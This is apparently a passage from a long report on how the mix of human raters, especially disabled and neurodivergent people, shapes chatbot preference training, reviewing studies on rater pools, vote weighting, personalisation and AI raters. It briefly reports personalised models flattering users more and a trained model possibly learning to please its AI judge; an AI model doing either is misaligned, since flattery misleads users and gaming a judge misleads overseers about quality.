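Suppose a user asks whether a job application letter is ready to send. The direct answer points out that the second paragraph is weak and explains how to fix it. The gentle answer praises the letter and mentions the paragraph near the end. In this invented example, 80% of neurodivergent raters prefer the direct answer, compared with 40% of other raters.

If neurodivergent people make up a proportion p of the raters, the share of choices that go to the direct answer is:

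0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p

When 10% of raters are neurodivergent, 44% of the choices favour the direct answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the direct answer's reward score minus the gentle answer's is then ln(0.44/0.56) = −0.24, compared with ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 when no raters are neurodivergent. The gentle answer scores higher in both cases, and the direct answer overtakes it only when more than 25% of raters are neurodivergent.

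The chatbot's behaviour also depends on how hard the developers push it towards high scores. In the standard method, the odds that the trained chatbot gives the direct answer are:

original odds × exp(gap / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for differing from the original model. The last column of the table assumes that the original model gave both answers equally often and that β is 0.1, a fairly weak penalty.

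| Neurodivergent share of raters | Choices for the direct answer | Reward gap | How often the trained chatbot is direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |
| 10% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 56% | +0.24 | 92% |

Making neurodivergent people 10% of the raters raises the frequency of direct answers from 2% to 8%. Most users would never notice this change, and 8% is far below the 44% of choices that favoured directness. If the chatbot always gives its most likely answer, the extra raters change nothing. Taking a majority vote among three randomly chosen raters per pair before training would widen the gap to −0.36, because the direct answer would win only 41% of the votes at a 10% share.

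### When a small group can change the result

The share needed to tip the balance depends on both groups. If a proportion a of neurodivergent raters and b of the others prefer the direct answer, the tipping point is:

(0.5 − b) / (a − b)

When other raters are almost evenly split, a few people can decide the outcome. If 48% of them prefer the direct answer, the tipping point falls to about 6%, so a 10% share is enough. A near tie may also mean that most people would accept either answer. In that case, changing the winner would do the other raters little harm, and most of the neurodivergent raters would be better off. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) calls it an open question what a pooled preference measures in such cases.

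Questions about disability are another exception. A reward model can learn to prefer different kinds of answer to different questions. A company could send questions about disability mainly to disabled raters, who would then be a majority on those questions while remaining a small part of the workforce. Coyne gives a reason for doing this, distinguishing a representative pool, which matches the population's proportions, from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of relevant differences. Coyne argues that diversity matters more for finding out how answers harm people, because people outside a group often can't anticipate what will hurt its members.

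According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), training a reward model on pooled comparisons works roughly like a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of beating another answer picked at random, so it also depends on which other answers are offered. The rule favours compromises that few people strongly dislike.

Suppose the model also writes a plain answer, which names the weak paragraph and adds one kind sentence. Neurodivergent raters all rank the plain answer first, the direct one second and the gentle one last. Everyone else ranks the gentle answer first, the plain one second and the direct one last. In a straight vote between the plain and gentle answers, the plain one wins only if more than half of the raters are neurodivergent. Under the Borda count, it wins if more than a third are, because every rater also gives it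 points for ranking above the direct answer.

Because of that credit, adding similar options can change the winner, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns. If the model wrote two more near-copies of the direct answer, the plain answer would need only a fifth of the raters to win, although nobody's opinion had changed. In real training data, raters also compare only a few of the possible answers, so the Borda count is only a rough guide.

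Finally, a company can learn from disabled raters without changing the average, by reporting results by group. In the worked example, the overall figure of 44% looks like mild disagreement, but a separate figure for neurodivergent raters would show that four in five dislike the usual answer. The company could respond by adding a tone setting, or by checking each new version with the same group. By the sample-size formula used earlier for blunt and gentle answers, detecting a 40-point gap takes only about 20 people in each group.

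### Models trained on different groups' ratings

The best experiment on real raters is in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to questions about gender. Each person scored five answers on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness.

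Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

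The researchers then used DPO to train separate copies of seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

| Ratings used for training | What changed | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White people's instead of Black people's | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

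The choice of raters changed the models' behavior by roughly three to five percentage points. The effects were also specific to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings didn't noticeably change the models' emotional awareness. By analogy, training on disabled people's ratings of condescension might make a model less condescending without changing much else.

In the last row of the table, the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness, even though those participants had given the original answers higher scores. One likely reason is that satisfied raters give a model less to correct. Another is that a single AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored every model by the same standard, and Black raters might have scored them differently. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether the model trained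 on a group's ratings suited that group. An experiment with disabled raters would also need disabled people to judge the finished models.

Ali and colleagues also used all the raters' toxicity scores to compare ways of handling disagreement. They measured how much each method reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Method | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
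| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's score | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. Having about three times as many training labels can't be the main reason, because averaging produces one label per answer and did almost as well. Averages and full sets of ratings both preserve some of a dissenting rater's opinion, while a majority vote discards it. The poor result for unanimous items is less surprising, because raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, which left little data.

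Lower toxicity weakens the argument that companies must discard minority judgments to make a model safe. It doesn't prove that the model served minorities better, because nobody measured how well each version suited the people who had been outvoted.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about disability. The extended version of the paper (2025) lists the participants' age, gender, country, ethnicity and politics, but not whether they were disabled. This was a missed opportunity to train a separate set of models using disabled participants' data, as the study did with data from only 138 Black participants. If 16% of the participants were disabled, as in the world's population, there were about 175 of them.

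The researchers removed roughly one in four recruits for inattentive, rushed or uniform ratings, and the same gap makes it impossible to check whether disabled people were overrepresented among those removed.

### A public constitution with a principle on disability

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help write a chatbot's rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and added their own. The participants roughly matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers didn't select for disability, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI.

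Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and unsuitable statements, which left 275. Software then divided the voters into two groups with similar opinions. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' rates of agreement, and they kept the statements that scored at least 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other would pass with 0.77, but one with 98% and 70% would fail with 0.69. This protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but disabled people would benefit only if their votes were distinctive enough for the software to detect.

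The result was a list of 75 principles, which Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints beside the company's own list of 58. Principle 14 of the public list favours answers that are "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". Anthropic's list opposed discrimination and stereotypes in general but didn't mention disability.

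Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and tested both with BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. A question might describe two job applicants, one of them a wheelchair user, and ask which was unreliable. If the question doesn't include enough information to tell, the right answer is that it's unknown, and a model that picks the wheelchair user shows bias.

The model trained on the public list had a lower bias score in all nine categories: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation, and socioeconomic status. The difference was comparatively large for disability, and the researchers think the list's emphasis on accessibility may explain this. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language, and people found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, raters slightly preferred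 the model trained on Anthropic's own list, equivalent to it winning about 53% of direct comparisons.

This experiment shows the effect of written principles, not of disabled raters. Both models learned from the same human ratings of helpfulness, and an AI model applied the principles. We don't know how many of the participants were disabled, or whether a disabled person suggested principle 14.

Even the link to principle 14 is uncertain, because the two lists shared only about half of their ideas. The public list also includes a request for answers that are "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". Training on that request could easily lead a model to say that the text doesn't give enough information, which would explain why bias fell in every category. To isolate the effect of principle 14, researchers would have to train the model again without it.

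BBQ also measures assumptions about disabled people, and a model could make none of them and still give a blind user an unreadable table.

### Separate pools of raters

If proportional hiring gives disabled people too little influence, a company could collect their ratings separately. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, but without a pool of disabled raters. They used three pools of American raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 online comments.

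The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. But these averages combine disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the control pool's average toxicity score differed from a specialist pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale.

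For example, one writer said they felt "the same fear for the gay members of my family". Four of the five control raters called this toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. When another writer called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour, all five LGBTQ raters objected and no control rater did.

About 71% of the comments with large disagreements mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose two-thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two groups.

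They also trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's labels. Each score below is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a harmless one.

| Test set | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a hate speech test | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, from news sites | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

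No pool of raters produced the best classifier on every test. The classifier trained on African American raters' labels did better than the control classifier on harmless comments containing the word "Muslim", but worse on those containing "gay" or "queer". Similarly, labels from blind raters might improve how a model treats blind people but slightly worsen how it treats autistic people, so a single pool of disabled raters would be a poor substitute for separate pools for different disabilities.

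The main objection to specialist pools is that they turn a few people into spokespeople for a group and require them to reveal a sensitive fact about themselves. To protect raters' privacy, Goyal and colleagues had an outside firm recruit them and pass on only labels with pseudonyms. They also kept ambiguous comments about the two groups out of the entry test, so that raters couldn't fail for having their own view of them. To address the first concern, a company can consult a pool only about text that concerns its members, and keep their disagreements in the data. It still has to decide what to do when two pools disagree, which Goyal and colleagues leave to future research.

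### Giving some votes more weight

A company could count each disabled rater's vote more than once instead of recruiting more disabled raters. This differs from the psychometric weights tested on labels about autism, which depended on individual test scores. In the worked example, where ten of the hundred raters are neurodivergent, each of their votes would have to count three times for the two answers to tie.

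Weighting could be unfair to everyone else. With a weight above three, the chatbot would give most people an answer that 56% of the raters had rejected. Weighting also magnifies the quirks of a few people, which is a serious problem if three of the ten neurodivergent raters do most of the rating.

Coyne replies with an argument from voting theory. People who lose a vote have reason to accept the result if they can expect to win on other issues. Someone whose tastes differ from the majority's on length, tone and layout may lose every time, so a company could reasonably give that person's preferences more weight on some of these.

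But Coyne also thinks a chatbot's tone is largely up to the company. There is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks, so it has no moral duty to consult anyone about it. Offensiveness is different because it depends on a community's standards. On this view, disabled people have a much stronger claim to influence what counts as condescending than to influence how direct a chatbot should be.

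The distinction is less clear for disabled users than Coyne's examples suggest. If an autistic reader doesn't recognise a hint as criticism, they won't learn from it that their letter needs work. A long preamble makes a screen-reader user wait longer for the answer. When style determines whether someone can use the answer, it is more like a ramp than a colour scheme, and leaving it to the company's taste is harder to defend.

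Weights can also adjust automatically. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested adaptive group weights on the task of ranking answers as different demographic groups would. The best version scored 0.95 on a fairness index, where higher is better, and 0.61 for average agreement with the groups. A model trained on the population's average preferences scored 0.83 to 0.89 for fairness and 0.31 to 0.50 for agreement. The two models also differed in training method, so the weights may not explain the whole difference. A company would still need to know who is disabled to calculate such weights.

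Grouping raters by taste might avoid that problem. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates three groups of 20 raters, one preferring concise answers, one detailed and one technical. The method uses patterns in raters' repeated choices to group them, and keeps each group's preferences separate while the reward model learns. Nobody would have to disclose a diagnosis, and an autistic person who likes long answers would be grouped with others who do too. But the simulated groups were equal in size and followed their assigned tastes at least 80% of the time. Real groups may be much smaller and less consistent, which would make them harder to find.

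### Writing the preference down

A written principle doesn't depend on the number of disabled raters. If a company decides that its chatbot should state criticism plainly, it can write that down and train the model to do it, even if 60% of raters would choose the gentle answer. The public can also read the principle and object to it, which they can't do when a preference is only implicit in thousands of raters' choices.

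The principles are vague. The public list that includes flexibility towards disabled people also includes "clear and concise answers", friendliness, and good manners in every situation. None of these principles determines whether feedback should begin with praise or with the weak paragraph. In constitutional AI, a model makes that choice when it applies the principles, and whether it can stand in for disabled raters is a separate question.

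More specific principles would reduce the problem. "State the main criticism in the first two sentences" leaves much less to interpretation than "be accessible". Disabled people could help write such rules and then check sample answers, which would require far fewer people than rating the whole dataset. But a precise rule may suit only the people who wrote it. Some autistic adults in Jang's and Wohn's studies wanted warmth and others found it useless, so any fixed rule about tone would disappoint some of them.

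### A model for each user

Personalised training avoids choosing one tone for everybody. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this with an example that reverses the one above. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, training on the average produces a direct model that suits the minority badly. The paper adds that the losses accumulate for someone who is in the minority on formality, detail and style at once.

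Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation with the 530 people who returned to PRISM after two years. They trained one model on everyone's earlier ratings combined. For another, they used each person's own ratings to learn a small set of numbers, which was added to the model's input before every question. Participants talked with both models without knowing which was which. They also tried the original model and a version that was given a written description of the participant.

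| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the original (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to each person's ratings | 31.8% | +5.78 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Given a description of the person | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people, while adapting the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points. The written descriptions did badly partly because they led to shorter answers. The experiment also used fairly small open models, so descriptions may work better in the leading chatbots.

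A small average gain from personalisation can hide a large gain for a few people. If one participant in 20 gained 20 points and everyone else gained half a point, the average would still be about 1.5. Disabled people with unusual needs could be among those few, but Kirk and colleagues didn't compare disabled and non-disabled participants. The original PRISM answers were also limited to about 50 words, so the models had little chance to learn who wants a long answer.

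The main objection is that a personalised model may learn to please its user instead of helping them. Both trained models flattered people more than the original did, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and acted more like a friend. Participants rewarded both behaviours. For the autistic workers whose job coach worried about misleading advice, a chatbot that agreed with them more readily could be worse than a slightly awkward one. But the model trained on pooled ratings had the same fault, so avoiding personalisation wouldn't remove it. Developers could personalise layout and directness while holding every version to the same standard of accuracy.

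Participants also found it more acceptable for a chatbot to learn their preferences from their own ratings or stated wishes (an average of 74 out of 100) than to infer them from things like chat history or psychological traits (53). Some autistic interviewees similarly wanted a menu they could fill in themselves. New users, who haven't rated anything yet, would get the default tone, so the choice of raters would still matter for them.

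Personalisation is least useful when the person affected by an answer isn't the one asking. A manager might ask how to talk to a deaf employee, or a parent might ask whether an autistic child will ever live alone. A model adapted to the manager or parent could learn to give the condescending answer they find reassuring, and the employee or child couldn't change its settings.

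## Can an AI rater stand in for disabled people?

In a test published in October 2026, two AI models predicted which of two descriptions a blind person would prefer about as well as other blind people did. The test had only four raters and covered one narrow task. Models told to answer as if they were disabled have done worse. However, most of those tests used old or small models, and hardly any involved choosing between two chatbot answers.

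### Written principles and invented people

With AI feedback, a model judges which answer in each pair better fits a written principle, such as the public constitution's line about accessibility. Developers can record the model's confidence as well as its choice, for instance 80% for answer A.

In persona prompting, developers ask the model to rate answers as a particular kind of person, with a prompt such as "You are an autistic adult". Developers who do this assume that the model has learned from its training text how autistic adults differ from other people.

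Anthropic's experiment with the public constitution combined human and AI labels, but we don't know how much of the preference data for the leading companies' late 2026 chatbots comes from AI. That makes it hard to say how many human choices are left for disabled raters to influence.

Some researchers who build tools for blind people already train models on AI labels. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025), Kim, An and colleagues studied descriptions of streets for blind pedestrians. Six blind or low-vision people first rated sample descriptions. They liked a brief overview followed by details, and preferred distances in metres or steps to vague warnings about cars. The researchers turned these preferences into criteria, which 25 sighted people used to score a test set. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored about 1,570 more items for training.

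### Why use an AI rater at all?

AI raters are cheaper and faster than people. A company could get a million AI labels instead of recruiting tens of thousands of people to find a few hundred autistic raters by chance. Strong models can also match human preferences more than 80% of the time on general chat, according to research cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026).

Kim, An and their colleagues add that it would be unsafe to collect ratings from blind people as they walk through traffic. AI raters could also spare people the kind of distress the South Korean red-teamers reported.

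The realistic alternative to an AI rater is often a person without a disability. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026), a review of research on AI tools for making websites accessible, reports that in many studies, researchers test their tools on themselves, students or developers. An AI rater that did better than a sighted student would be an improvement, even if it did worse than a blind person.

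But some judgments depend on the rater's situation. Kim, An and their colleagues accepted that sighted people couldn't say whether a description would make a blind pedestrian less afraid, so they replaced that question with ones sighted people could answer, such as whether the description mentioned hazards, though a description can pass every such check and still be frightening. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), a study of video narration, therefore has sighted raters check the narration against the picture and blind listeners judge whether it makes sense without the picture.

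### Four blind raters and two recent models

Psychias and Gao (2026) ran the best test on recent models, reported in *AD4EDU*. They studied audio description (spoken narration of what a video shows) for recorded university lectures. Four blind or low-vision students in Switzerland each compared 400 pairs of descriptions, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 judged the same pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the same description as each student, excluding ties.

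| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.5% | 56.3% | 74.5% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 73.5% | 57.1% | 73.7% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| The other three raters | – | – | – | – | 64.1% |

Guessing would give about 50%. The models matched a student's choices at least as well as other students did, although the study was too small to detect modest differences. Both models predicted Rater 2's choices much less accurately than Rater 3's, so a company that relied on the models' labels would serve some blind people better than others.

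An AI rater can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still ignore what a minority of them prefer. Suppose 70% of blind listeners prefer the longer description in every pair. Two random listeners then agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An AI rater that always picks the longer description agrees with a random listener 70% of the time, but it never picks the one the other 30% want. It would have higher average agreement than a human rater, but its ratings would show none of the disagreement among listeners.

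Psychias and Gao also tested written rules. They assembled 45 rules, mostly from professional guidelines, and a blind accessibility specialist reviewed 13 of them. GPT-5.5 then applied the rules. On pairs in which one description was deliberately made to break a rule, GPT-5.5 picked the better description in 88.3% of the cases where it gave a verdict.

The students' choices fit some rules better than others. One rule requires the narrator to name what a lecturer is pointing at when the lecturer says only "this term". On pairs testing that rule, GPT-5.5's verdicts matched 89.1% of the students' choices. On pairs testing length, its verdicts matched only 16.5%, because the rules favour short descriptions and the students usually chose the longer one.

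The students may have been wrong about length in practice. They heard each description by itself, so a long one never covered the lecturer's voice. In the real recordings, half of the available pauses lasted half a second or less. A fairer test would play the descriptions during the lecture. Even so, a company that had only the AI's labels wouldn't have known about the disagreement.

The researchers then used DPO to train small models on 3,052 pairs, none of which a blind person had judged. The average score GPT-5.5 gave one model's descriptions rose from 5.37 to 6.32 out of 10. But when two AI judges compared the new descriptions with the old ones directly, neither clearly preferred the new ones. No blind person rated the trained models, so the higher score may only mean that the model had learned to write descriptions that an AI judge scores highly.

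### When AI raters prefer warmth

AI raters can recognise the same quality in an answer as people do but value it differently. In one case in *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 AI models and seven people compared two answers. All the raters who saw a difference agreed on which answer was warmer and which was more direct. The models chose the warmer answer 15 to 6, while the people chose the more direct one 4 to 3.

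One case proves little, particularly when the human majority was so narrow and the dataset is missing the end of the warm answer. But it does show why it isn't enough to check that an AI rater understands "direct". An AI rater could correctly identify the blunt answer in the earlier job application letter example and still pick the gentle one every time.

Adding a second AI judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* uses two judges and treats its results as exploratory wherever the judges disagree too much. This is a sensible check for random error, but it won't catch a bias that both judges share, such as favouring warm answers.

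### Telling a model that it scored high for autistic traits

In *Beyond Keywords*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2025) tested persona prompting by asking four open models to label 2,121 sentences about autism, taken from AUTALIC, as ableist or not. Some prompts told the model it was an annotator with a very high score on the Autism-Spectrum Quotient. Others gave it examples labelled by a particular group of human annotators. The researchers grouped the annotators by test scores, so "autistic" meant a score of at least 38 out of 50, not a diagnosis.

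Neither method helped much. The models still flagged the self-description "aspie". They also accepted sentences that called autism a deficit or illness, even after being given 58 examples of such language that people had labelled ableist. One writer said that talking to neurotypical people was like playing chess with a colour they couldn't see, and only one of the four models recognised this as a figure of speech.

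The researchers conclude that the models reproduced biased annotators' views better than those of autistic or accepting annotators. This conclusion is less secure, because the annotator with the most implicit bias in the work on weighted votes objected to nearly every sentence. A model that flags too many sentences could therefore match that person's answers without reproducing the bias. The researchers also published agreement as standardised scores, which rank the prompts but don't show how often a model was right.

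The evidence that models rely on keywords has another weakness. The prompt limited the explanation of each decision to under five words, which leaves little room to discuss who is speaking and why. The labeling errors are real, but explanations this short can't show how the models made them.

The results may not apply to current chatbots. All four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the studies of ableist comments showed that chatbots' judgments can change direction within a few model versions.

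### Rewriting posts in an autistic voice

In *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias*, Rizvi and colleagues asked models to rewrite AUTALIC sentences twice, once as an autistic person talking to other autistic people and once as a neurotypical person talking to other neurotypical people. This task differs from rating, but it tests whether a model told to be autistic portrays autistic communication as distinct from neurotypical communication. After removing unusable output, the researchers had 13,274 pairs of rewrites from seven models.

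| Comparison with the original sentence | Neurotypical version minus autistic version |
|---|---|
| Shared words (scale from 0 to 1) | +0.019 |
| Similarity of meaning | +0.001, not significant |
| Change towards a positive tone | −0.010 |

The models preserved meaning equally well in both voices. The autistic versions shared slightly fewer words with the originals, and with so many pairs, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But it doesn't show that the autistic versions were less authentic, because a good rewrite may use different words. The researchers also acknowledge that their measures don't assess whether a text sounds like an autistic person.

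The researchers found more striking failures by reading the output. Mistral NeMo often wrote only "Rewritten Sentence:" for the autistic version. Gemma 3 and one version of DeepSeek-R1 described the task instead of doing it. Dolphin Mistral invented small talk for neurotypical readers and grievances for autistic ones.

The autistic and neurotypical versions had an average similarity of 0.66, where 1 means identical, so the claim that most models wrote nearly identical text for both is overstated. Mistral NeMo scored 0.859, which is hard to reconcile with the report that it left the autistic version blank and wrote a proper sentence for the neurotypical one. Perhaps it often produced only a heading for both.

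The prompt may also have caused some of the failures. It told the models to save their work in an Excel file, which text-only models can't do. Words such as "file" and "excel" appeared in the output, and the researchers say they can't separate this effect from the others.

### Did alignment training cause the failures?

Rizvi and colleagues blame alignment training, the stage in which developers use preference data and similar methods to make a model helpful and safe. They argue that this training rewards what most raters find acceptable and so removes minority ways of speaking. The argument is plausible, since pooled ratings favour the majority, but the experiment doesn't test it.

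The researchers started with ten models, which ranged from 135 million to 20 billion parameters and differed in maker, training text, purpose and settings. One was a safety filter designed to output a short verdict, so its failure to rewrite sentences is weak evidence about autism. Dolphin Mistral, which its developer had deliberately trained to be "uncensored", also failed, which is some evidence against the theory. The researchers didn't give the same prompts to any model before and after alignment training, which they would have to do to isolate the effect of that training.

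Another possible cause is the text that models first learn from. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) points out that online writers rarely state their own identity, so someone who writes "blind person" may well be describing someone else. A model that learns from such text could imitate outsiders' ideas of blindness even without alignment training. Wang and colleagues found similar problems in an "uncensored" model, which fits this explanation better than one based on alignment training.

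### Blind and ADHD personas

Wang and colleagues compared four models with 3,200 Americans from 16 demographic groups. The only two disability groups were people with ADD or ADHD and people with impaired vision, including colour-blindness. The study also had a group with no disability, but none for autism, dyslexia, deafness or limited mobility.

Some people described life as a member of their own group and gave political opinions, while others tried to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to. For each of the four models, the researchers used six measures of similarity to test whether its answers were closer to the real members' or the imitators'.

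For impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitators' in 18 of 24 comparisons on daily life and 27 of 48 on politics. One model's answer about immigration began, "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances". The problem wasn't consistent for ADHD. The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every group. When the researchers increased the randomness of GPT-4's output to get more variety, it produced gibberish before its answers varied as much as people's.

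The study's tasks most relevant to rating chatbots were judging whether comments were toxic and rewriting sentences more positively. The researchers used these tasks only with groups defined by race or gender, and the models didn't consistently resemble imitators on them. The researchers consider AI more acceptable for such tasks than for describing what it is like to be disabled. All four models date from 2023.

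Models also tend to make disabled personas implausibly cheerful. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026), three models wrote 1,080 social media posts as people who were autistic, blind, deaf or depressed, had cerebral palsy, or had an unspecified disability. Depending on the model, 96% to 99.7% of the posts were positive in tone. Of 1,250 posts by real disabled people on Reddit, 53% were negative. A software test for signs of depression found none in GPT-4o mini's posts, even those it wrote as a depressed person.

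People often go to Reddit when something is wrong, so real disabled people are probably more cheerful on average than those posts suggest. The models were also older and cheaper. The study didn't have the personas rate anything, but if the same tendency affects ratings, a disabled persona might approve of the uplifting stories that many disabled people find patronising.

Park, Beltran and colleagues found a different stereotype in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026). They had four copies of GPT-4o mini work together, with one labelled autistic. In interviews afterwards, the model portrayed the autistic character as struggling and the others as responsible for accommodating them. An AI rater with this stereotype might favour answers that offer too much help, but this too is untested.

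### Why a longer description can make things worse

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested whether developers can fix a crude persona by adding detail. The study tried every combination of the traits recorded for each human rater, using five open models on five tasks. None of the datasets recorded disability, and the models had only 3 to 12 billion parameters.

On toxicity, four of the five models agreed more with human raters when the prompt included one to three of the rater's traits. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 to 0.323 when the prompt gave the rater's politics and whether they were LGBTQ. Listing all eight traits never produced the highest agreement, and for most models it was significantly worse than the best shorter list.

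Part of that pattern comes from the method. There are 56 ways to choose three traits out of eight but only one way to use all eight, so the best three-trait prompt had many more chances to score well by luck. The politeness results are more convincing because four of the five models did best with no traits, even though there were 31 possible combinations of traits that could have scored better by luck. Adding race alone cut one model's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. Human groups differed only slightly on these emails, which came from POPQUORN, so a model that exaggerated the differences would easily make its ratings worse.

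Disability could be different, particularly for ableist text, where the gap between human raters is larger. But some autistic people want warm answers and others find them useless, and adding age, job and education to the prompt doesn't specify which kind of person the model should simulate. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues more generally that richer personas fail to reproduce individuals. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that GPT-4o didn't accurately simulate 30 people's judgments of writing style.

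### What to leave to the AI

AI raters seem most useful for applying rules that disabled people have already endorsed and that leave little room for personal preference. For example, a model can check thousands of answers for unlabelled images or for criticism that is only hinted at. On the 57 lecture pairs where all four blind students agreed, every AI judge matched them more than 87% of the time. On the other pairs, a company needs to know who disagrees and why, and an AI rater that gives one answer per pair can't provide that information.

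Personas are harder to justify. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), which presents a tool for simulating how different users might get through an interface, cites criticism that older exercises, such as blindfolding sighted people, can lead participants to think less of disabled people's abilities. Designers can inspect and edit the tool's assumptions, and the paper doesn't claim that the tool speaks for neurodivergent people. A persona could similarly help a company think of questions to ask disabled raters, as long as nobody counts the persona's answers as the raters' own.

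Using AI for the bulk of the labels would still require some disabled raters to check them. If a model's true rate of agreement with a group is about 67%, the margin of error from 400 independent choices is:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 400) ≈ 0.046

A company could measure agreement to within about five percentage points with 400 choices spread over many people. It would need a separate sample for each group it wanted to check, and new samples whenever it changed the rating model.
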